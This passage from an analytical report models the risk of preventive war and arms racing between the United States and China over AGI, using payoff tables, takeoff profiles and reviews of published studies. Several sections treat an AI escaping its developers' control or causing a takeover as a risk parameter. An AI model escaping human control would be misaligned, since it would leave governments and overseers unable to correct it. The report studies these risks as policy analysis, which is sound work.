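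The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. If they do, they expect to bear much of the cost of attacking now in a later war anyway. Suppose a government sees a 70% chance of an equally costly war in future and believes that fighting now would replace it. The extra cost of attacking then falls from 60 to 18, and the fast takeoff seen early passes the test even between nuclear powers.

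An arms race can also weaken crisis stability through its expense alone. Powell describes how a state may attack because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If a successful attack would also spare the attacker 30 in future racing costs, a 50% chance of success adds 15 to the expected benefit. The expected benefit of attacking in the slow takeoff then rises to 25, enough to justify the cheap attack.

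### What the test leaves out

A government can usually wait, learn more and attack later, but the test leaves out this option. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.5 and *C* is 20. Attacking now has an expected gain of 5, so it passes the test. But if the government waits until it knows whether the danger is real, it can avoid an unnecessary attack. If *s* has fallen only to 0.4 by then, waiting has an expected gain of 10. If *s* has fallen to 0.25, the expected gain from waiting is only 2.5, and the government does better to attack now.

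Uncertainty can therefore either encourage an attack or postpone it. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary in Spanish, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is. The arithmetic suggests that the outcome depends on how quickly the chance to attack is disappearing.

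The single value for *s* also hides the possibility that an attack only delays the rival. A year's delay might be very valuable to a government that could catch up in that time, but almost worthless otherwise. The attack might also convince the rival to rebuild in secret with fewer scruples about using what it builds, which would mean the attack lowered *p* for now but raised *L* later.

Besides attacking or doing nothing, a state could copy its rival's research. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies do the expensive pioneering, collect the results through espionage and try to use them more effectively. An attack on those companies would damage the research that China hoped to copy.

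### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. In the passage Clark quotes, they say the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Leaders would have to hold all of these beliefs at once, and also believe that force would work with consequences they could accept.

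They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense in terms of the test, though the more familiar scenario is a laggard bombing the leader's data centres. A state that already has AGI knows the technology is possible. It might also use AGI to plan a better attack and to blunt retaliation, which would raise *s* and lower *C*. But the leader has less to fear than the laggard does, so its *L* may be smaller.

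Rendall and colleagues add reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean striking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing going to war over that.

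In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that if both are true, China and Russia would have to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might rationally risk war to stop it.

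Katzke and Futerman accept that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. However, the attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. The strike could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They think the non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because those options seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation. In this report's terms, they argue that leaders would judge *L* to be very high and persuade themselves that *C* is low.

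Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a significant risk of provoking war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The state might keep its project secret, though they consider this unlikely at the scale such a project would need. Or its rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, which requires a close race, and that is not what advocates of an American lead have in mind.

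This is an effective reply to anyone who makes both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman say they do not defend the assumptions. Their argument is therefore more compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate than it first appears, because they describe what governments would do if they all became convinced and say little about how probable that is. The argument also requires a particular kind of takeoff. Katzke and Futerman say that progress must be very fast to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could otherwise keep up, but an attacker must also recognise the danger before the work is finished. This corresponds to the middle row of the table.

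Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack either. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The Cuban case is better evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks than that they will attack, because Kennedy accepted a risk of war but chose a naval blockade and a bargain over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted.

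Mueller notes that Japan entered a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the AGI race. *s* can then be quite low if peace looks bad enough. But Japan's enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter because the harm they would cause is so obvious. He is more concerned about small or deniable attacks that seem low-risk and then escalate.

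### Beliefs about AI and the decision to attack

Each of *p*, *s*, *L* and *C* is a leader's belief. Mueller's central argument is that deterrence and stability depend less on how fast states approach AGI and what happens when they reach it than on what decision-makers expect about both. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise might still attack to avoid being disarmed. Conversely, a real and growing danger won't provoke an attack if no leader believes in it.

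It is hard to know what Chinese leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and have the espionage capability to do it well. It also says that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If China's government shares that doubt, watching American progress closely would not frighten it, at least until results proved it wrong.

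Chinese observers may also see a private American company's AI as belonging to the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that after AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind, Chinese military analysts treated that commercial laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power. A privately built model could therefore raise *p* in Beijing even if the US government had no claim on it.

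Patell and Guest distinguish three things a rival might be unsure about: whether AI can provide a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten other states' survival. The first two belong in *p*, and doubt about the third lowers the expected loss *L*. If a Chinese leader puts each at 70%, *p* is 0.49 and *L* falls from 100 to 70. Multiplying these by an even chance of a successful attack gives about 17, just short of the cost of even the cheap attack, so the leader has good reason to wait despite finding every part of the threat likely.

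In the same calculation, raising each figure from 70% to 80% brings the product to nearly 26, so it might take little persuasion to change the decision. If Chinese leaders take American rhetoric about AI literally, they have grounds to raise both *p* and *L*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

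Mueller therefore advises a state that is leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He doubts that the US government could do much to moderate expectations, since companies seeking investment have strong incentives to inflate them and a much louder voice. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but they may be more willing to attack once they are convinced of its importance. Advisers have other reasons to tell governments the truth. One is that leaders' ignorance may not last, and they could learn the truth suddenly in the middle of a crisis.

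### Taiwan

If an AI race contributes to a war, the most likely place is probably Taiwan, where the United States and China already have a reason to fight. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

AI could be only part of the motive for an attack. Suppose Beijing sees a benefit of 55 in taking Taiwan, for reasons unrelated to computing, but holds back because it expects losses of 60 from the war. An attack would also cut its rival off from the island's chips. If that slowed the American programme as much as the attack in the table, it would add 10 to the benefit even in the slow takeoff, enough to make Beijing attack. These figures are also invented, but the mechanism requires only a government that is already close to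 fighting, whether or not anyone believes in an intelligence explosion.

A lead in AI could also change the military balance around the island without affecting nuclear deterrence. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He notes that those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. If the United States expected China to gain this ability, it would have its own reason to worry about waiting, although Fearon thinks dispersing its forces and making them mobile could restore much of their protection.

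A war that started for reasons unrelated to AI could also lead to attacks on data centres. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it.

### From prevention to preemption

The potential target can make the same calculation as the attacker. If American officials conclude that Chinese leaders have begun to see an attack on the American AI programme as worthwhile, they will act rather than wait for it.

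They might disperse the programme. If spreading the computers over more sites cuts *s* from 0.5 to 0.2, the product for a fast takeoff seen early falls from 40 to 16, and even the cheap attack is no longer worthwhile. But new data centres take time to build, and meanwhile the old sites remain exposed and the rival can see that its opportunity is ending. Dispersal can therefore strengthen the rival's motive to attack before the work is finished, even though it removes that motive afterwards. This is the commitment problem again, on a shorter timescale.

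They might also launch a preemptive attack on the forces that threaten the programme, which Mueller includes among the ways of protecting it. That possibility would give China reason to fear for its missiles and command networks, whatever it thought about superintelligence. A government that had considered its rival's reasons for attacking might well put the chance of an attack above the 57% threshold in the original strike game.

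Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise Powell as arguing that a state in this position faces the equivalent of a large, rapid shift in power, because it must either use the advantage of striking first or let its opponent have it. Preventive war and preemptive attack therefore have the same underlying cause, but the shift that prompts a preemptive attack may take minutes instead of years.

The pressure to strike first depends on the kind of attack each side expects. A covert cyberattack on a training run would leave the target's missiles intact, so the target would lose little by waiting until it was sure it was under attack. Waiting would be riskier if the target expected a missile raid on dozens of data centres, because preparations for one would look much like preparations for a general war.

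The other response is to hurry. If the American programme can finish before China is ready to attack, the situation moves from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, and the product falls from 40 to 8. But hurrying protects the programme only once it is too late for an attack to work. Until then, it makes a decisive advantage look more likely and shortens the time China has to attack successfully. China would also have no reliable way to tell whether the programme was rushing to become safe from attack or to dominate.

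## When does speeding up look better than holding back?

A race for a prize has a winner, unlike the arms race in Richardson's equations. Suppose A is 24 months from superintelligence and B is 25 months away. If A spends two extra months on safety tests, B arrives first. In a missile build-up, the same delay would only leave A slightly short of missiles for a while. But if arriving first secures a lasting win, A loses the whole prize, so small leads matter and restraint looks like a large sacrifice.

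A prize doesn't make every competitor hurry, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews economic models, dating from around 1980 onward, in which firms compete to make a discovery. Some firms rush to preempt or leapfrog a rival, while others fall behind and become discouraged. A firm that gives up loses what it has spent, but a government that expects the winner to dominate it would lose far more, so it is less free to drop out.

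### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for speeding up in 2024. He argued that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently, and that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand its value and be tempted to break out of a treaty and finish first. He also argued, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, that a country with a healthy lead, unlike one in a tight race, can "cash in" part of it by stopping for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

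Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings a decisive advantage, it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They also think the other side has a good point about alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. Researchers may need very capable systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down could also slow alignment research.

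If somebody is going to build superintelligence regardless, it is probably safer for the more careful developer to have a six-month lead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that racing for that lead works only if China does not attack while the United States pulls ahead, the United States can then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and it actually wants to use its lead for safety. Racing also reduces the time for safety research that a lead is supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it.

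### Three games

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reduces much of this dispute to one number, the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. In its model, each state is equally likely to finish first. Winning with a controlled AI is worth *W*, losing to one is worth −*W*, and a loss of control is worth −*D* to both states. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0.

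Let *W* be 10 and *D* be 90, and suppose both governments estimate a 5% chance of losing control. The table gives A's expected payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

| 5% chance of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −14 |
| A races | 5 | −4.5 |

If A races alone, it has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90, for an expected payoff of 5. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get −4.5, although both would prefer to hold back together and get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and arms race stability is impossible unless the payoffs change.

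At 20%, the game changes.

| 20% chance of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −26 |
| A races | −10 | −18 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt (or trust dilemma), after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to settle for a rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here.

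The crossover comes when the chance of losing control equals *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% with these numbers. The essay quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. A threshold that high would require losing control to be less bad than winning is good.

Both tables assume that the first AI to arrive determines the outcome, so a second adds no danger. If instead both states finish their systems, and each system has an independent 20% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 36%.

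| 20% chance for each AI | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −26 |
| A races | −10 | −32.4 |

Racing is now worse for A whatever B does. In this game, called harmony, each state would stop even if it knew the other would not. With these payoffs, harmony begins at a risk of about 11%. Whether a slower rival's AI could still cause a disaster is therefore almost as important as the size of the risk.

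A stag hunt can easily end in a race. In the second table, A should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that B will too. If the risk of losing control were 11%, just past the crossover, A would have to be 90% sure. The essay is right that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a state cannot lose to a rival that isn't building anything. But A needs more trust in B when losing is worse. If the loss from defeat were 30 instead of 10, A would have to be 62% sure of B's restraint at a 20% risk, up from 44%.

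Confidence can also make racing look better than a treaty. If A has an 80% chance of finishing first and sees only a 5% risk of losing control, a mutual race is worth 1.2 to it. A would then turn down even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

A model can also produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out disaster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability down, so a state that pauses alone must lose. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment lies in the future. Many governments may think this way, but it assumes the answer to the question on which the first two tables differ.

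### Why a shared disaster might not deter

It seems natural that a large enough disaster would stop any race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. He starts from the theory of investment under uncertainty, which normally advises waiting when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. His model has two states that could deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't, each state loses *D*, whoever deployed it. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

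Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500. A state prefers leading to following once the AGI's value, *V*, exceeds 12.5, but it expects to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If *V* is 100, the expected payoff is −30 from deploying and −100 from following, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 262.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without slowing any state down.

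Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as its threat to retaliate is credible. In that case *D* appears only in the payoff from attacking, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In his model of an AGI race, waiting offers no protection from a rival's mistake.

The result gets worse if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If a government believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, leading gains another 50 in the example, because it replaces a riskier deployment with a safer one. That government would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, which would either have no effect or strengthen each side's wish to deploy before a rival it considers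 less careful.

The cancellation is correct, but it depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy, which is why the follower gets −100. If neither deployed, both would get 0, but Tan leaves that outcome out of the comparison. This is like looking only at the column in which B races in the small tables above. *D* cancels there too, and A does better by racing in both tables. Tan acknowledges that his model begins once the race is under way. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose beforehand and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Safety also improves with research time in Tan's model, but he compares the leader and follower at a single moment, so the comparison omits the benefit of a joint delay.

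Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which in the example would have to be about 48% before the states waited as long as their joint interest required. The second is to make a state that deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit equal to twice *D*, which Tan admits is impossible when *D* is the loss from global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help a little.

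Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), published by RAND, also allows attacks on the rival. It models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition intensifies the competition. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. As in the essay's model, a shared danger can make restraint worthwhile, provided that restraint reduces it.

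### Can a pause be selfish?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would stop racing out of self-interest. Each state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. In their model, pausing only slows a state down, and someone still wins. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from losing control, *C*, on the same scale.

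If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the paper's lower setting, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is still stable in this case once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so losing control need only be somewhat worse than winning is good. Below that figure both states race. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. Between the two figures the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 they are in harmony.

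Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states were equally careful. The leader has room to pause, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by cutting corners, and it will do so until *C* reaches about 3.9. A large lead therefore reduces the pressure on the leader to rush, but it can leave the course of the race up to the less careful state.

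Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 makes a mutual pause stable at a *C* of about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has much the same effect, and also lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 2.2. This uncertainty variable measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formula.

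Luck is also the reason pausing alone can be worthwhile. The state that pauses still has an 18% chance of getting there first, and if it does, both sides avoid the racer's 15% risk. If the uncertainty is halved, that chance falls to 5% and *C* has to exceed 50. The case for a unilateral pause is weaker than the case for a mutual one because it would fail if pausing meant giving up.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and several founded safety institutes, but American policy has since moved in the opposite direction.

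### Is racing self-defeating?

The preventive-war argument in Katzke and Futerman's paper is part of a larger claim that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that racing is a mistake. Those reasons depend on superintelligence being able to overpower a great power's armed forces. It would be catastrophic if the owner of such a system lost control of it. The very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would make that more likely, because it would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

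Winning the race might also destroy the liberal democracy that the United States was trying to protect. The few people in charge of the winning system, whether at a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think a secret, hurried project would be especially hard for a democracy to supervise. Americans who want to race to protect liberal democracy need to explain how it would survive if they won.

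Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. These numbers strongly favour cooperation, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

In one of their own examples, however, the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers that outcome just as bad. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead, but it would stop if an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%. The self-defeat argument is therefore a strong reason to seek a verifiable agreement, but a much weaker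 reason to stop without one.

### Would winning bring domination?

Most of these models assume that the first state to arrive gains a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They imagine a scale of AI capability on which a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, which is difficult to keep. Thieves can copy a finished model, and the security of leading AI companies is generally rated at level 2 or 3 on a scale where only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Competitors can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or use sabotage to hold the leader back.

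An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before any of this could close it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and that if that happened, no state would dominate the others.

They put their case into a payoff table that starts as a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. The dangers of racing reduce the 2 to 1, and the doubts about domination reduce the 4 to 3. Racing and restraint then pay the same if the rival holds back, but racing still beats restraint by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their conclusion relies on a further claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival much less likely to race, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is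 certain to race regardless. They also set aside the possibility that extinction would be far worse than defeat. Including it would help their case more than either of the changes they make.

### Do the two governments think they are racing?

A government that is confident of its lead and unworried about losing control of AI would refuse even an enforceable treaty, and American officials often talk as if they fit that description. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. In September 2026 President Trump insisted that the country was ahead of China and would stay there, and Rendall and colleagues find little concern in his administration about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

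American policy is less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point to the repeated loosening of export controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the race to be decided within a few years would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips needed to win, unless it thought that dependence on American chips would hold the rival back. In late 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that Washington's main aim was still a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

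There is less evidence that China is racing. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of the supposed race and concludes that the story of China being determined to win it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. Public statements are also poor evidence about any secret programme.

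Official Chinese plans have put more weight on diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI in industry, science and public services. A government with that aim is in a build-up without a finish line, and a few months' delay at the frontier does it little harm. Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI might give an advantage to the state that spreads it through its economy rather than the one that leads its development.

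The models also treat each country as a single player. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. A 10% chance is enough to make the race a stag hunt if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Their companies still compete, partly because each has rivals at home as well as in China. Two governments could both prefer restraint while their companies remained in a prisoner's dilemma.

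Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose Beijing fears losing control of AI enough to prefer mutual restraint, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the US will hold back. Under the payoffs in the second table, Beijing should then hold back too. If American speeches about winning lower its estimate to 40%, it should race, even though neither country's labs have changed what they are doing.

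## Which speeds and shapes of takeoff make each kind of instability worse?

In the earlier test, a fast takeoff made attacking worthwhile only if the rival noticed it early enough to act, so the danger of a takeoff doesn't depend on speed alone. It also depends on whether progress comes in one leap or many steps, whether it reaches every field at once, and how far apart the rivals are. The four profiles below are simplified, and real progress could change from one to another.

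### Four profiles

In the most dramatic profile, one side discovers a new method and goes from rough equality to a large lead within weeks. Its rival gets no warning and, as in the earlier case of a fast takeoff seen late, would achieve little by attacking the AI programme. But the leader would still need time to turn the model into better weapons and defences, so the rival might be tempted to start or threaten a wider war while its forces still matched the leader's. Powell identified this kind of large, rapid shift in power as a cause of war.

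Fear of a jump could also lead a government to attack before any jump happens. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance each month that its rival will make a jump, or about 30% over three years. With the earlier figures (a loss of 100 if the rival jumps and an even chance that an attack works), attacking now has an expected benefit of 15, which is less than the 20 the attacker would lose in the low-loss case. At 2% a month, the chance over three years is about 52% and the benefit rises to 26, which exceeds that loss. Evidence of a jump would arrive too late to use, which weakens a common argument for restraint, that waiting brings better evidence.

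The possibility of a jump also encourages both sides to fund many research teams and to keep enough chips on hand to exploit a new idea quickly. Once one side has jumped, the other has less reason to add chips, because they won't supply the missing idea, and would do better to steal that idea.

With fast continuous growth, both sides improve rapidly along the same path, a few months apart. This is very bad for arms race stability, because extra spending or a skipped safety test can change who is ahead, and neither side is far enough behind to give up. The effect on crisis stability depends on the gap. A state two months behind may still expect to win, and attacking would invite retaliation against its own promising programme, whereas a state eight months behind and watching the leader speed up has less to lose. A laggard is probably most tempted to attack when it has just concluded that it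 can't catch up but still thinks it could do serious damage.

Slow growth that is uneven across fields gives both sides more time. One state might lead in software and drug discovery while the other leads in drones and factory robots. Neither faces complete defeat, and a state that falls behind in one field can adjust or bargain, so it has little reason to attack its rival's programme. The arms race may never end, though, since each side can always find a field where it is behind.

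Uneven progress also creates dangers in a crisis. A breakthrough in finding submarines would frighten a nuclear power even if AI remained mediocre at everything else. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI which falls short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively, a serious flaw in a system that helps to make nuclear decisions. And because AI is hard to count and assess, they expect rivals to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, so both might go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

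The fourth profile is a pause in which both sides stop training more capable models but keep making and buying chips. While the pause holds, neither programme is becoming more dangerous and neither side has much reason to attack. But suppose a decisive training run would take 12 months on the chips available when the pause begins, and each side's stock doubles every year. After two years the same run would take about 3 months, if the software could use all the chips efficiently. Each side would then have much less time to respond if the other restarted, so it would have more reason to restart or attack on suspicion alone. The arms race also continues in chips and power supplies unless the pause covers hardware.

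| Profile | Incentive to attack | Incentive to build up |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump by one side | Low beforehand unless leaders expect a jump; high just after it, until the leader has armed itself | High for both beforehand; lower for the laggard afterwards |
| Fast continuous growth, rivals months apart | Moderate while the laggard hopes to win; high once it loses hope but can still do damage | Very high for both |
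| Slow, uneven growth | Low, except over a field that threatens nuclear forces | Moderate, with no obvious end |
| Pause, then rapid catch-up on stockpiled chips | Low during the pause; high when either side suspects a restart | Moves to chips and power during the pause; very high afterwards |

### What is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose A is four months ahead of B on the same path. If capability doubles every four months, A is twice as capable as B. If it doubles every two weeks, four months contain almost nine doublings, and A is about 400 times as capable. In general, the ratio of their capabilities is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

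Faster progress also makes intelligence reports go out of date sooner. A two-month-old report understates A's capability by a factor of 1.4 if that capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 20 if it doubles every two weeks.

A capability ratio of 400 is not a ratio of military power, partly because of how capability is measured. If "capability" means the length of task an AI can complete, and B's AI can do a week's work, then A's can do two weeks' work in the slower case and nearly eight years' work in the faster one. Nobody knows how to convert such figures into ships sunk or missiles intercepted. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good measure of the kind temperature has, where each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Saying that one AI is 400 times as capable as another requires an even stricter scale, with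 a true zero.

The lead also lasts only four months in both cases, unless A keeps advancing or stops B from following. A might design a much better sonar in an afternoon but need years to build and install it, and by then B would be well past A's present level. The ratio matters more where software can act directly, as in a cyberattack, because A could use its advantage before B caught up.

Nuclear retaliation also depends more on thresholds than on ratios. If A's 400-fold lead still left B with ten missiles that could get through, A would not have disarmed B. A twofold lead could matter more if it were just enough for A to find B's last submarines.

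### Is a long approach more dangerous than a short one?

Sarah Kreps argues for faster progress in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, in which governments must guess at each other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba under deep uncertainty. Faster progress would shorten the period of guessing, provided rivals could follow it through published evaluations, the amount of computing power in use and disclosures about new models. She also thinks AGI could calm later crises by helping leaders forecast how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

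This argument works only if a faster approach to AGI shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. If a slow approach takes 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. If a fast approach takes 2 years at 5% a year, the total is about 10%, but at 10% a year it is 19%, slightly more than for the slow approach. The argument also requires the danger to fall once AGI arrives. Kreps expects it to, because she sees AGI mainly as a tool for prediction and planning, but it might rise if AGI gave one state a large lead.

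She assumes fairly slow progress. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so even if competition brought it forward, there could still be a decade to prepare. Her argument depends most on rivals being able to see what is happening. She accepts that a state that discloses its progress may lose out if its rival doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. The volume's editors also ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely in the first place.

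Miles Brundage draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In his chapter, he argues that nuclear rivalry became somewhat stable only after governments had spent a long time working out ideas such as mutual assured destruction, investing in diplomacy, opening talks between their armed forces and agreeing on confidence-building measures. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as he says it regularly does in the private sector, so governments might not have time to learn what a rival's behaviour meant before they had to respond.

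He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and cause great harm before people can intervene. He compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A flash war depends on how fast AI systems act, not on how fast they improve, so slow progress could still end with both armies using automated weapons that respond in milliseconds.

Brundage's argument requires the military balance to change nearly as fast as software does. His evidence comes from companies, where a new model can overtake a competitor's product on the day of its release. No navy can replace its submarines that quickly. He also assumes that governments would use extra time well. By his own account, the superpowers had no hotline until after the Cuban missile crisis, so 17 years of relatively slow change did not produce one without a serious scare. The stronger version of his argument may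 be that governments need time after a scare, and would not get it if capability were doubling every two weeks.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, from "a thousand incremental steps" at different times in different fields, and probably over a longer period than some advocates suggest. In areas such as biology and strategic decision-making, he thinks cause and effect are too complex for even a hugely intelligent AI to have simple, proportional effects. Discoveries would still have to be tested and products manufactured. A government would therefore never face a single moment when its rival was about to become supreme, or an obvious deadline for attacking. He worries more about smaller dangers accumulating, such as terrorists using AI or systems escaping control.

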